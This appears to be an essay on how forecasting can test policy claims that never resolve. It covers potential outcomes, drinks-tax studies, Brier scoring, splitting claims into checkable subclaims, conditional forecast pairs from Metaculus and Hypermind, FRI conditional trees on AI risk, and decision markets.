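# Conditional forecasts and checkable subclaims as proxies for policy judgement

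## Why claims about policy effects never resolve

Arguments for a policy usually rest on a claim about its effect, such as that a city tax on sugary drinks will reduce obesity. Forecasters say that a question *resolves* when it receives an agreed true answer against which they can score forecasts, as happens with the question of whether a city council will vote for the tax by December. The claim about obesity never resolves because it is a *counterfactual claim*, which concerns the difference between what happens with the policy and what would have happened without it. Only one of those two histories takes place, so nobody can observe the difference.

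This makes it hard to decide whom to believe about policy, whether the adviser is an economist or an AI model, because a track record includes only questions that resolved, and the policy question never does. Researchers have tried to get round this by using proxies, which are related questions that do resolve, but it is harder to establish how strongly a good score on the proxies supports the original claim.

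Voters in Berkeley, California, adopted the first such tax in the United States in November 2014, at one cent per fluid ounce, and it took practical effect in March 2015, according to ChangeLab Solutions (2026), a non-profit that works on public-health law. More than eleven years later, researchers with access to health records can estimate how many adults in Berkeley have obesity, but nobody can look up how many would have had it if voters had rejected the tax.

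### The outcome nobody observes

Statisticians have a standard notation for this. Let Y(1) be the obesity rate in a city, in some later year, with the tax in force. Let Y(0) be the rate in the same city and the same year without it. These are the two *potential outcomes*, and the effect of the tax is the difference between them:

Effect = Y(1) − Y(0)

Berkeley has the tax, so the obesity rate in its health records is Y(1). Suppose, with invented numbers, that this rate is 20%. If it would have been 23% without the tax, the tax cut obesity by three percentage points. If it would have been 19%, the tax raised obesity by one point. The records would be the same in both cases. A long-range forecast, such as one of world population in 2100, can eventually be checked, but Y(0) for Berkeley can never be observed.

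To estimate the effect, researchers therefore need a stand-in for Y(0), typically built from data on other places. *Associations of the Philadelphia sweetened beverage tax with changes in adult body* (Petimar, Roberto and colleagues, 2024) does this for Philadelphia, which began taxing sweetened drinks at 1.5 cents an ounce in January 2017. It uses health records to compare body mass index (BMI, weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres) in the city with BMI in other parts of Pennsylvania and New Jersey. Among 175,675 adults measured both before and after the tax, the BMI trend in Philadelphia rose by 0.03 per quarter once the tax began, which on its own might suggest that the tax had failed. But the trend in the comparison areas rose by 0.06, so the estimated effect is a fall of 0.03 per quarter, or about 0.32 by the end of 2019. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the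 range of effects consistent with the data, runs from a fall of 0.85 to a rise of 0.20.

The subtraction assumes, as Petimar and colleagues acknowledge, that without the tax Philadelphia's old trend would have continued, apart from any change that also appeared in the comparison areas. No later measurement in Philadelphia can confirm that. The estimate also depends on which patients are included. In a broader sample of 587,121 adults, the estimated fall was larger and its interval excluded zero. When the researchers kept only people from the first sample with a measurement in every year, the estimate became a rise of 0.01 per quarter, with an interval that included zero.

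*City-Level Sugar-Sweetened Beverage Taxes and Changes in Adult Body Mass Index* (Liu, Young and colleagues, 2025) compared 178,931 patients in Berkeley and three other Californian cities with drinks taxes against 865,343 patients in 40 matched cities without one. Across the four taxed cities together, it found no statistically significant change in BMI or in the share of adults with overweight or obesity. In Berkeley, average BMI fell by 0.16 relative to the matched cities, but the share with overweight or obesity changed by only −0.1 percentage points (interval −1.8 to 1.6). The effect may differ for children. *Sweetened Beverage Tax Implementation and Change in Body Mass Index Among Children*, a study of 6,313 children in and around Seattle, found a small but statistically significant reduction in BMI.

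A sensible person would update on these estimates, but they don't settle the claim the way an election result settles a bet on the election. A supporter of the Berkeley tax can cite the estimate for BMI, an opponent can cite the one for the share of adults with obesity, and either can dispute whether the matched cities were a good comparison.

Randomised trials ease the problem by creating two groups that are alike on average, so the average outcome in the untreated group can stand in for the missing average in the treated one. In *Fireside Chat with Philip Tetlock*, Tetlock, a psychologist who ran the best-known studies of expert forecasting, said that with a control group "you don't need the counterfactuals anymore". That is slightly too strong, since a trial never shows what would have happened to any one participant in the other group. Berkeley is a single city, and its voters chose the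 tax rather than having it assigned at random.

When there is no control group, people have to imagine what would have happened otherwise. In the early 1990s Tetlock asked experts whether the Soviet Union would still exist if Ronald Reagan had never been president. He recalled in *Edge Master Class 2015* (Tetlock, 2015) that the answers tracked political ideology so closely that the question could have served as an item on an ideology scale. Liberals and conservatives agreed on how easily history could have differed, and both accepted, for example, that an assassin nearly killed Reagan in 1981. But they disagreed about what would have followed. Tetlock compared this to running experiments in which "you always get to invent the data in the control group".

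### How to score a forecast that does resolve

For questions with an answer, scoring is a solved problem, or nearly so. The usual measure is the *Brier score*: take the stated probability, subtract the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), square the result, and average over all the questions. Lower is better. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance that Berkeley will still levy its tax at the end of next year. If it does, the score is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. If the city has repealed the tax, the score is (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64. Someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25 every time. (Some publications add up the squared errors for "yes" and "no", which doubles all these figures.)

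Squaring the error makes the Brier score a *proper scoring rule*, one under which forecasters do best, on their own expectations, by stating what they believe. Let p be the forecaster's true belief and q the number that he or she reports. The expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The first term on the right does not depend on the report, q. The second is zero when q = p and positive otherwise, so a forecaster who reports anything other than their true belief expects a worse score. A rule that used the absolute difference between q and the outcome would lack this property, because a forecaster who believed 70% would do best to say 100%.

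Life outside tournaments often resembles the second rule. In another session of *Edge Master Class 2015*, the political scientist Robert Axelrod pointed out that an analyst who says 95% and is right has done fine, but one who says 100% and is right becomes the person everyone consults. Exaggerating from 95% to 100% worsens the expected Brier score by only 0.0025. Tetlock noted that under some other, much harsher proper rules, a forecaster who says 100% and is wrong never recovers.

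A second measure is *calibration*, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. But a forecaster can be perfectly calibrated and still nearly useless. Tetlock described one who only ever says 60% or 40% and whose events happen 60% and 40% of the time, which gives an expected Brier score of 0.24. A calibrated forecaster who can say 90% and 10% instead scores 0.09, because they are better at distinguishing events that will happen from those that won't. The literature calls this ability resolution or discrimination.

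None of this lets us observe Y(0), the outcome without the policy. Imagine two advisers who both give an 80% chance that Berkeley's obesity rate will be below 21% in a certain year, with the tax in force. One thinks the rate would have been 24% without the tax, and the other thinks the tax makes no difference. Their Brier scores will be identical whatever happens, even though they will give opposite advice to the next city considering a tax. No scoring rule can distinguish them on that question, because they disagree only about what would have happened without the tax.

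### Seeing a policy and imposing it

A forecast can be made conditional on the policy. For example, it can estimate the chance that a city's obesity rate falls below some level if the city adopts the tax. This is P(Y|X), the probability of the outcome Y given that we observe the condition X. A policymaker needs P(Y|do(X)), the probability of Y if someone imposes X, regardless of what would otherwise have caused X.

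A forecast conditional on a policy differs from the policy's effect when whatever leads a place to adopt the policy also affects the outcome. In Liu and colleagues' Californian data, 59.6% of patients in the taxed cities had overweight or obesity before any tax began, against 71.4% in the matched cities, so knowing that a city has a drinks tax is a reason to expect leaner residents even if the tax has no effect.

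Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, give an example in which the bias runs against the policy. A steep carbon tax might work well and still look useless in a conditional forecast if politicians would pass one only once Florida was already under water. The conditional question resolves if the tax passes, but it may not measure the tax's effect. The paper's remedy is to ask forecasters what would follow if a government implemented the policy immediately, with everything else held constant. This question does ask about the policy's effect, but the answers can't be scored without an experiment. Nobody is going to implement the policy that day, so the answers become, in the paper's words, "counterfactual claims that can never be objectively resolved".

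### Rigour and relevance in forecasting tournaments

Tetlock came to forecasting through a counterfactual dispute. In 1984, as he tells it in the *Fireside Chat*, liberals feared that Reagan was pushing the Soviet Union back towards Stalinism, and conservatives thought the Soviet system could not change. Neither camp foresaw Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms, but afterwards both explained them easily. Conservatives said American pressure had forced the change, and liberals said it would have happened anyway. Tetlock decided to record experts' predictions before events happened.

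The resulting study, which Tetlock published as a book in 2005, gathered about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) reports that the experts were overconfident and had difficulty beating even simple statistical models. Tetlock says that when they claimed 85% confidence, they were right roughly 65 to 70% of the time.

A tournament followed in 2011, funded by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. Five research programmes competed for the best Brier score on more than 200 questions, on topics such as the price of Brent crude oil and clashes between China and Japan in the East China Sea. The Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock helped to lead, won. Its best methods of combining forecasts beat the simple average of a control group by 60%, and its top 2% of forecasters, the "superforecasters", did not slip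 back towards the average the following year. It is therefore well established that accuracy on questions that resolve can be measured, and that selection, training and teamwork can improve it.

Tetlock, one of the organisers, described a trade-off between rigour and relevance. Rigorous questions resolve within a set time and leave no room for argument about the answer. But policymakers want to know things like whether the eurozone is stable or what Vladimir Putin intends, and "those are not questions you can enter into forecasting tournaments". The tournament could ask about Spanish bond yields instead, but Tetlock conceded that the answer to any single question of that sort is weak evidence about the eurozone. He noted that critics compare this approach to a drunkard looking for his keys under the lamp because the light is better there. *Two directions for research on forecasting and decision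 making*, a review on an online forum, also names relevance and cost as obstacles to using these methods in practical decisions.

The eurozone question is vague, but a patient committee could replace it with sharper ones. Other relevant questions are merely slow to resolve. A question about a policy's effect can be precise and still have no answer, and better drafting cannot fix that.

Tournament advocates respond by judging the adviser instead of the claim. Tetlock and colleagues argue that if supporters of one policy keep assigning better probabilities than supporters of another, the less accurate side comes under pressure to reconsider. This seems reasonable if accuracy on the questions that resolved carries over to the one that did not. Tetlock asked his own seminar whether forecasters who had predicted, before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the sectarian conflict that followed should also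 be trusted about what would have happened *without* an invasion. He said only that he did not think their record was meaningless. Axelrod answered that it depends on how similar the questions are. Skill at predicting American decisions might be no guide to skill at predicting Iraqi politics, but two questions about Iraqi politics probably draw on the same knowledge.

In an 80,000 Hours interview, *Phil Tetlock on predicting catastrophes, why keep your politics secret*, Tetlock asked whether someone who learns to be well calibrated about poker hands will also be well calibrated about the effects of rising interest rates. He said the transfer of such training is modest.

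### Why the question is pressing for AI

Language models have made resolvable questions easy to produce. Researchers now score models on thousands of them, and some use models to write the questions and look up the answers. The easiest to produce in bulk come from data published on a schedule, such as economic indicators and sports results, and many of those are trivial or closely correlated with one another. Automation has increased the number of rigorous questions far more than the number of relevant ones. Meanwhile, people ask the same models about policy, and may naturally want to treat a good forecasting score as a reason to trust the advice.

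A good forecasting score can be weak grounds for trusting a model's policy advice. Tetlock estimated that about 70% of questions in one year of the IARPA tournament resolved in favour of the status quo. A program that gave every possible change a 30% chance would have been well calibrated on those questions and would have scored about 0.21, better than the 0.25 from always saying 50%, without representing any causes. Leading models do far more than this, but we can't tell from a score alone how much of it comes from extrapolation and how much from understanding what would change if someone intervened. Advice on a drinks tax depends on that understanding.

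Several proxies might narrow this gap: the checkable parts of a policy claim, conditional forecasts, early indicators of later outcomes, the results of randomised trials and natural experiments, and simulated worlds in which researchers can replay history without the policy. For claims that still cannot be resolved, another possible proxy is the agreement and consistency of forecasters' answers.

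## Splitting a policy claim into checkable parts and a remainder

Policy arguments contain predictions, even when the people arguing don't state them. Tetlock and colleagues give the example of central bankers, who must weigh the risk of setting interest rates too high against that of setting them too low. A dispute about a drinks tax contains predictions about shop prices, sales and diets, and many of these resolve even though the claim about obesity does not. One way to make progress is to separate out the predictions that resolve, score them, and state what is left.

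### The drinks tax as a chain

The procedure has five steps:

1. State the claim, including the place, the policy, the outcome and the date.
2. Write down the chain of causes by which the policy is supposed to produce the outcome.
3. Turn each link into a question with a date and a source of data.
4. Mark the links that will resolve.
5. Name the *remainder*, which is whatever is left of the claim after removing every checkable part.

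An imaginary city will introduce a tax of one cent an ounce in January 2027. The claim is that obesity there will be lower in 2031 than it would have been without the tax. A sceptical forecaster might give the links in the chain the following invented probabilities. Each assumes that the links above it have held.

| Link | Question, date and source | Probability | Resolves? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
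| Shelf prices rise | Will taxed drinks cost more in December 2027 than in December 2026, in a survey of the city's shops? | 0.9 | Yes |
| Purchases fall by a fifth, net of shopping outside the city | Will a panel of households that scan their receipts buy at least 20% less in 2028 than in 2026, wherever they shop? | 0.6 | Yes |
| Calorie intake falls | Will average intake in the city's 2029 diet survey be lower than in its 2026 survey? | 0.5 | Yes, if the city runs the survey |
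| Obesity is lower than it would have been | None | 0.4 | No |

Multiplying the four numbers gives 0.108, so the sceptic sees about an 11% chance that the tax works by this route. (The chance that it works at all should be somewhat higher, since a 15% fall in purchases might still do some good.) Suppose an optimist agrees with the sceptic on the first three links but puts the last at 0.8, which gives a product of 0.216, or about 22%. The two would get the same score, because they disagree only about the remainder.

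Checking the links can refute a claim of this kind but can't establish it. If the first three links all hold, the sceptic moves to 40% and the optimist to 80%, so the gap between them grows from 11 percentage points to 40. If shops absorb the tax and prices never rise, both must reject this route, which brings their estimates together.

Turning a link into a question also changes its meaning slightly. The claim depends on the tax causing purchases to fall, but the question covers only whether they fall. If people across the country are giving up soda anyway, the question can resolve "yes" even if the tax has had no effect. The remainder therefore includes the causal part of every link, as well as the whole of the last one. Measuring the tax's effect would require a comparison group, as in the Philadelphia and Berkeley studies.

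On the other hand, a first attempt at the chain can leave more in the remainder than necessary. The last link in the table combines three questions: whether the fall in calories lasts, whether weight responds to a fall of that size, and what would have happened without the tax. Another diet survey in 2031 could settle the first, so if the sceptic doubts that the fall will last, that part of the disagreement is checkable. It makes sense to keep splitting the last link until nothing left in it can be checked. The rest can only be assessed indirectly, for example by whether a forecaster's answers are consistent with one another.

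It helps if both sides use the same chain. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests using another forecaster's decomposition and assigning one's own probabilities to it, since correcting a flawed model is easier than building one. In the drinks-tax case, the sceptic and the optimist would see within minutes that they agree on the first three rows and disagree only from the fourth.

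### Question clusters

Many of policymakers' concerns do not break down into a neat chain of checkable claims. Tetlock gave the example of whether China will become more aggressive. He proposed that experts write a *question cluster*, a set of small resolvable questions that each bear a little on the large one. Forecasters in the tournament would give separate probabilities that China will try to interdict American naval forces in part of the western Pacific, clash with Japan over contested islands, move against the Philippines at the Second Thomas Shoal, and raise its defence spending. The answers would then shift opinion on the large question.

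How far the answers to small questions should shift someone's confidence in the hawkish view of China depends on likelihood ratios. The likelihood ratio for a "yes" is its probability if the hawkish view is right, divided by its probability if that view is wrong. If this ratio is 1.5 for each of five questions, someone who starts at even odds and sees five "yes" answers should move to odds of 1.5⁵, or about 7.6 to 1, which is a probability of 88%. This assumes that the five events are independent once we fix whether the hawkish view is right. If a single naval dispute produced all five, they provide about as much evidence as one, and the probability should be nearer 60%.

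The political scientist Margaret Levi raised a different problem when Tetlock presented the idea. She said that each Chinese action might be a response to its own circumstances, so many of them together need not mean that China would act more aggressively on something big. Tetlock agreed, and said that a cluster only shifts a debate toward one side or the other. I think Levi's point is serious for policy claims, because somebody has to judge what the small answers imply for the large question, and that judgement is part of the remainder.

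Tetlock also described a contest between rival camps, such as Keynesians and supporters of austerity. Each camp would write ten or twenty questions that it expected to answer well, and a camp would win by outperforming its opponents on both sets. He admitted in 2015 that nobody had yet built clusters on a large, systematic scale, and that famous pundits had little to gain from entering. Tetlock, Mellers and Scoblic argued more broadly in *Bringing probability judgments into policy debates via forecasting tournaments* (*Science*, 2017) that tournaments could make policy debates less polarised by holding participants accountable.

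Clusters have since come to link forecasting with scenario planning, in which organisations imagine several futures and prepare for each. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Issue Decomposition* explains that this link is attractive because planners can't prepare for every scenario and forecasts lose accuracy the further ahead they look. It cites a proposal by Scoblic and Tetlock for clusters that give "early, forecastable indications of which envisioned future is likely to emerge".

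The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University set out such a procedure in *Future Indices* (2020). It starts from a broad scenario, breaks it into predictors, and finds measurable quantities for each predictor. A crowd forecasts those quantities, and the forecasts are combined into an index of whether the world is moving towards the scenario. The forecasts can be scored against outcomes, but the weight each quantity deserves in the index is a matter of judgement and cannot be scored that way.

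### Conditional trees and the value of an answer

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), where Tetlock also works, has gone furthest in measuring how informative a question is. It tested this on the question of whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100, defined as a fall in the world's population below 5,000. For *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 experts, most of them worried about AI, and three superforecasters, for about an hour each. Each interviewee gave a probability of extinction, then named events, usually for three successive dates, that they considered at least 10% likely and that would change that probability a lot. The result is a *conditional tree*, a diagram whose branches show how each event would change the probability of extinction.

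FRI staff turned the interviews into 75 questions with criteria for resolving them. Eight superforecasters screened the questions at roughly a minute each, then spent about 20 minutes on each question in a shorter list. For every question *c* they gave the probability of a "yes" and the probability of the final outcome *U* if the answer was "yes". From these the researchers calculated the *value of information*:

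VOI(c) = P(c) × D(P(U|c), P(U)) + P(not c) × D(P(U|not c), P(U))

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. For a yes-or-no outcome, D(p, q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)). Because the score weights each change of mind by its probability, an event that would greatly change someone's view but almost certainly won't happen usually scores low. Dividing the score by its highest possible value for that forecaster gives the share of their uncertainty about *U* that they expect the answer to remove.

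The same formula applies to the drinks tax if we treat the chain as the only way the tax could succeed. Learning whether shelf prices rose would remove only 3.5% of the sceptic's uncertainty, because the sceptic is already 90% sure that they will. Learning whether the chain held as far as purchases would remove 21%, and learning whether it held as far as calorie intake would remove 47%. The other 53% lies in the remainder, which none of the checkable links in the table can resolve.

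By this measure, FRI's questions resolving by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions from the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold (p = 0.025). For questions resolving between 2050 and 2070, the ratio was eleven, but the difference was not statistically significant. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison slightly favours FRI, since the platforms were not trying to find informative questions.

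The values were small in absolute terms. The best question was whether, by 2050, AI systems will have killed more than a million people and experts will judge the world's response ineffectual. The superforecasters expected the answer to reduce their uncertainty by 6.34%. The second-best question, about AI systems shutting large numbers of people out of things like voting or their bank accounts, scored 3.55%, mostly because of one forecaster. That person gave the event a 0.5% chance but would have raised their estimate of extinction risk from 0.1% to 10% if it happened.

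The ranking also depended heavily on who did the rating. One question was whether, by 2070, the world would still lack a capable AI system with good evidence of alignment (roughly, that it does what its developers intend). A few concerned experts expected the answer to remove 14.71% of their uncertainty, compared with 0.37% for the superforecasters. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) has since opened the extinction question and four of the most informative indicators to public forecasts.

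The links in a conditional tree need not be causal. A campaign by drinks companies to repeal the tax might be a good sign that the tax was cutting sales, even though the campaign itself doesn't affect anyone's weight. Such signs are useful for prediction, but it is harder to tell whether an early sign can serve as a proxy for a policy's later effect.

### Convenient questions and important ones

The complaint about the drunkard and the lamp applies to chains too, since people may pick the links that are easiest to check. In a discussion in Tetlock's seminar of the Air France flight that crashed in the Atlantic in 2009, the advertising executive Rory Sutherland said he suspected that people similarly tend to blame whichever cause is easiest to fix. Ice had blocked the plane's pitot tubes, which measure airspeed, and airlines could replace those. Sutherland thought the cockpit design had also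 contributed, because opposite movements of the two control sticks cancelled out, but a cockpit is much harder to redesign.

With a drinks tax, the effect on shelf prices is easy to check. A researcher can collect prices in an afternoon, whereas a good diet survey takyears and relies on people reporting honestly what they ate. A forecaster could build an excellent record on prices in dozens of cities without being tested on calorie intake, let alone obesity.

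The reply to the charge of laziness is that questions can be ranked by information value, which rightly puts shelf prices last. FRI's results suggest that people who deliberately look for informative questions can find them. This is a good reply, but the value of information depends entirely on the forecaster's own beliefs about how the small question bears on the large one. The calorie question would remove 74% of the optimist's uncertainty and 47% of the sceptic's, and no observation will show which figure is right. FRI can survey its forecasters again after 2030 to see whether they change their minds as they said they would, but that would not show whether the evidence ought to persuade them.

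An informative question may also fail to settle an argument. McCaslin and colleagues measure this with the *value of discrimination*, the amount by which two people expect an answer to reduce their disagreement. It can be negative. The calorie question is the most informative one for the sceptic and the optimist, yet on this measure their expected disagreement more than doubles once they learn the answer. If the aim is to find out which adviser to trust, a question on which the advisers give different probabilities is more useful, even if each of them learns less about the tax from the answer.

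Finding such questions is hard when the two sides think differently. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 22 people from two camps. One camp put the risk of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the other put it at 0.12%. The participants worked together to find questions resolving by 2030 that would most change their beliefs. As in the conditional-trees study, the less worried participants tended to favour questions about concrete harms, while the more worried were more likely to favour questions about advanced capabilities or alignment.

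### Whether splitting makes forecasts better

Splitting a claim shows where people disagree, and might also make their forecasts more accurate. The classic work on this concerns estimates of unknown quantities. Donald MacGregor and J. Scott Armstrong found in *Judgmental Decomposition: When Does It Work?* (1994) that breaking an estimate into factors and multiplying them helped when the quantity was extreme and people were very uncertain about it, but often made estimates worse in other cases.

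Multiplying probabilities can compound small errors. If the sceptic had set each of the four probabilities in the drinks-tax chain 0.1 too high, the product would be 0.21 instead of 0.108, nearly double. Leaving out alternative routes makes the total too low.

Imagining many separate scenarios tends to push probabilities up. Tetlock described experiments in which people considered the various ways the Cuban missile crisis could have turned violent and gave probabilities that added up to far more than one. He said the same happens when people think about the future. Something similar may have happened at FRI, where seven superforecasters worked through sixteen combinations of events. Their average probability of extinction was 0.94%, compared with 0.25% in the main survey some months earlier. Two of the seven had raised their estimates about fourfold, and the other five had not changed theirs.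 McCaslin and colleagues say that either events in the meantime or the exercise itself could explain the change.

The best evidence for language models comes from Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*. They had an AI agent write three to five subquestions for each of 500 questions resolving in late 2025, such as whether a regulator would approve a drug. OpenAI's GPT-5 researched and forecast the subquestions, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro used the results in its final forecast. With subquestions, the Brier score improved from 0.141 to 0.132. The version with subquestions scored better in 94.4% of repeated resamples of the questions, so the improvement is probably real.

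It is less clear that the splitting caused the improvement. The version with subquestions also had more research, some of it gathered two days later, and the experiment did not test the model with the same extra research but no subquestions. The gain came from calibration, where the error fell from 0.026 to 0.008. Discrimination got slightly worse, falling from 0.091 to 0.083. These changes look more like better-adjusted probabilities than a better understanding of causes.

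MacGregor and Armstrong's improvement and the one for language models were both on questions with known answers, so the researchers could check that accuracy had improved. We can't tell from either result whether splitting helps with the last link of the drinks-tax chain. Bosse and colleagues suggest trying conditional questions next, such as whether an outcome will follow if a government enacts a given policy.

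## How conditional forecasts are asked, resolved and scored

Questions about what will happen if a government enacts a policy usually come in pairs. A forecaster gives the probability of an outcome Y if a condition X holds, P(Y|X), and the probability of Y if X does not hold, P(Y|not X). Once the organisers know whether X holds, they score the forecast whose condition was met and cancel the other.

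Metaculus' *Introducing Conditional Pairs* (2023) calls the condition the "parent" question and the outcome the "child". One early pair asked whether the market value of Alphabet, Google's owner, would fall below $1 trillion. The crowd gave this a 56% chance if Microsoft's search engine Bing reached 5% of the market by March 2024, and 44% if it did not. If Bing fell short, only the 44% forecast would be scored. A pair can show that two people who agree about Bing's market share and about Alphabet's value disagree about whether the two are related.

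Pairs of conditional forecasts also avoid a problem with ordinary forecasts about policy, which can change the outcome they predict. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, give the example of a forecast of rising Covid-19 cases, which may prompt a government to impose social distancing that stops the rise. If the government acts whenever the forecast is above 50%, and distancing always prevents the rise, no single forecast can be right. But a forecast of cases with distancing and another without it can both be right, because each specifies the government's response.

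### Identical scores, opposite advice

Suppose a city is deciding whether to tax sugary drinks, and two forecasters are asked whether its obesity rate will be below 21% in 2031. The first says 80% if the city adopts the tax and 50% if it doesn't. The second says 80% with the tax and 90% without it, perhaps because she expects people to switch to beer. The first forecaster's numbers support the tax and the second's count against it.

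If the city adopts the tax, the two forecasters get the same Brier score whatever the outcome, because they disagreed only about what would happen without the tax, and the organisers cancel that question.

A pair is still better than a single question, because the city might have rejected the tax, and then the two forecasters would have received different scores. Over many cities, some of which adopt the tax, their scores should eventually distinguish them, and sooner if their forecasts are further apart. Suppose that the true chance on the disputed branch is 50%, that one forecaster says so, and that the other is off by *d*. The expected difference between their Brier scores is *d*² per question, and it reaches twice its standard error after about 4/*d*² independent scored questions. For the two forecasters above, *d* is 0.4, so 25 untaxed cities would be enough. If they differed by only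 five percentage points, they would need 1,600. Disagreements about real drinks taxes may well be this small, because the estimated effects on weight are modest.

Even then, the record would cover cities that chose the tax and cities that didn't, and differences in their outcomes could have causes other than the tax.

### Conditions that are rarely met

The number of scored forecasts depends on how often the condition is met. If each policy has a 1.5% chance of adoption, the condition will be met about once in 67 questions. Someone who wrote 60 such pairs, each with one forecast for adoption and one for non-adoption, would have a 40% chance of never scoring an adoption forecast. Telling apart two forecasters who differ by five points on the adoption forecasts would take more than 100,000 pairs.

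Bold policies are usually the least likely to be adopted, but advice on them would be the most useful because nobody has seen them tried. Nearly every score for such policies comes from the "if not" branch, so a good record on them mostly reflects accurate forecasts of what happens without the policy.

Forecasters also have less incentive to be honest when the condition is unlikely to be met. Suppose a forecaster believes that a radical policy has a 10% chance of causing a recession but says 60% to put people off. On an ordinary question, this would worsen the expected Brier score by 0.25. If the policy has only a 1.5% chance of being tried, the expected penalty is 0.00375, about the same as for a six-point exaggeration on an ordinary question. Even a forecaster who wants a good score has little reason to spend much time on a question that will almost certainly be cancelled.

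One response is to choose conditions that could go either way. A close election suits this purpose, and its result changes many policies at once.

### The 2020 election questions

In early 2020 Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, commissioned forecasts from the platform Hypermind on how the United States would fare if Donald Trump won that year's election and if he did not. The forecasts covered five measures: Covid deaths, GDP, the S&P 500 share index, the employment rate among people of prime working age, and the country's rank in the World Happiness Report. Between August and November 2020, forecasters predicted each measure for the end of 2022 and the end of 2024. A staff member reviewed the 2022 results in *Some Thoughts on Conditional Forecasts*.

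Only the forecasts for GDP and the S&P 500 beat a uniform guess over the permitted range. The crowd underestimated the employment rate by four percentage points. It expected between 100,000 and 300,000 Covid deaths and gave zero probability to the actual figure of about 750,000.

The two presidents made little difference to most of the forecasts. For GDP and employment, the average forecasts on the two branches differed by less than 1% of the permitted range in both years. The gap for the S&P 500 was larger, at 7.5% of the range for 2022 and 5.4% for 2024, and the gap for Covid deaths was larger still.

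Forecasters who expect nearly the same economy under two such different presidents may be responding too little to the conditions in the questions. They may also be right, since presidents may have little influence on economic growth over two years. The reviewer leans towards the second explanation and concludes that the questions were badly suited to testing the method. The reviewer adds that other conditional questions do produce large gaps. On Metaculus, for example, the chance that the United States would restrict computing capacity before 2050 stood at 37% if very advanced AI arrived by 2040, and 22% if it did not. This shows that forecasters can respond to conditions, but not that they adjust their forecasts by the right amount.

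The reviewer also suggests, as a rule of thumb, distrusting any gap between two conditional forecasts that is smaller than the method's usual error. For the happiness ranking, the crowd expected the United States to come 19.9th under Trump and 18.4th otherwise. It came 15th, so the error was about twice the gap. For Covid deaths, the error was about 13 times the gap.

This rule is sensible if the errors on the two branches are unrelated, but often they won't be. Forecasters who failed to foresee new variants of the virus would probably have failed to foresee them under either president, and an error common to both branches disappears when we subtract one from the other. The predicted gap in Covid deaths could therefore be about right even though the forecast was far too low. Policy advice depends on this gap, but scores measure errors in the level of an outcome, so a forecaster could score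 very well on the S&P 500 and still be quite wrong about how much the president matters to it.

All five questions also depended on one election. Joe Biden won, so nobody can score the crowd's forecasts of what would have happened if Trump had won in 2020.

### The Conditional Cup

A tournament with many different conditions avoids relying on a single event. Metaculus' *Conditional Cup* (2023) ran from October 2023 to the end of 2024, with a new pair each week and about 60 pairs planned. The tournament page later listed 50 questions. Metaculus does not appear to have published how many conditions were met or how accurate the forecasts were.

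In a non-random sample of eleven of the Cup's question pairs, the condition held in one. For that pair, the crowd gave Bitcoin a 24% chance of passing $100,000 by 2025 if a particular candidate won the US presidential election, and a 3% chance otherwise. The candidate won and Bitcoin passed $100,000.

The pair closest to a policy question is about arms for Ukraine. The crowd gave an 8% chance that the Kerch Bridge, which links Russia to Crimea, would be knocked out before 2025 if Ukraine received Taurus missiles in 2024, and a 2% chance if it did not. When Metaculus asked again, the figures were 5% and 1%. So the crowd thought the bridge was four or five times as likely to be knocked out if the missiles came. Ukraine did not receive them, so only the second forecast was scored. The bridge survived, which gave the 2% forecast a nearly perfect score of 0.0004. Someone who thought the missiles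 were useless and put 2% on both branches would have scored the same, as would someone who put 90% on the first branch and 2% on the second.

The same thing happened with forecasts of war between the United States and Iran. The crowd put the chance of war at 15% if Israel carried out a deadly attack on Iran before 2024, and 2% otherwise. In a later pair, written by the Metaculus user NMorrison (2024), the chance was 8% with an attack before May 2024 and 1% without one. Neither condition was met, so the higher forecast was cancelled both times.

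The wording of a condition can determine which forecast an outcome is scored against. The crowd gave the Democrats a 48% chance of winning the 2024 presidential election if Biden announced before 15 July that he was dropping out, and 39% if he didn't. Biden withdrew on 21 July, after the deadline, so the Democrats' loss counted towards the 39% forecast even though they had run a different candidate.

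The final crowd forecasts on the question pages have an average Brier score of about 0.10 across the scored branches of all eleven pairs. We can learn very little from this seemingly good score. In six of the eleven pairs, the crowd gave 2% or less to something that then didn't happen, and the Bitcoin question alone accounts for half of the total error. The average also excludes the ten cancelled forecasts for worlds in which the condition was met.

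### Markets that choose the policy

With pairs like these, someone else makes the decision. The economist Robin Hanson proposed using the forecasts to make it, in what he called a *decision market*. Each option has its own market, in which people bet on what the outcome would be if that option were chosen. The decision-maker chooses the option with the best forecast and cancels the bets in the other markets.

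In *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (2011), Chen, Kash and colleagues show how this can go wrong. A manager wants to hire whichever of two developers, A and B, is more likely to finish a project on time. The current market forecasts are 60% for A and 80% for B. An expert believes the right figures are 70% and 80%, and will be paid for improving the forecast for whoever is hired.

If the expert honestly moves A to 70%, the manager hires B, and the expert earns nothing because they had nothing to add about B. But if the expert also pushes B down to 69% just before the market closes, the manager hires A and the expert collects the reward for correcting A's forecast. If the payment is the reduction in squared error, the reward averages (0.7 − 0.6)² = 0.01. The lie about B costs the expert nothing, because the manager cancels B's market. The chance of finishing on time is ten percentage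 points lower than if the manager had hired B.

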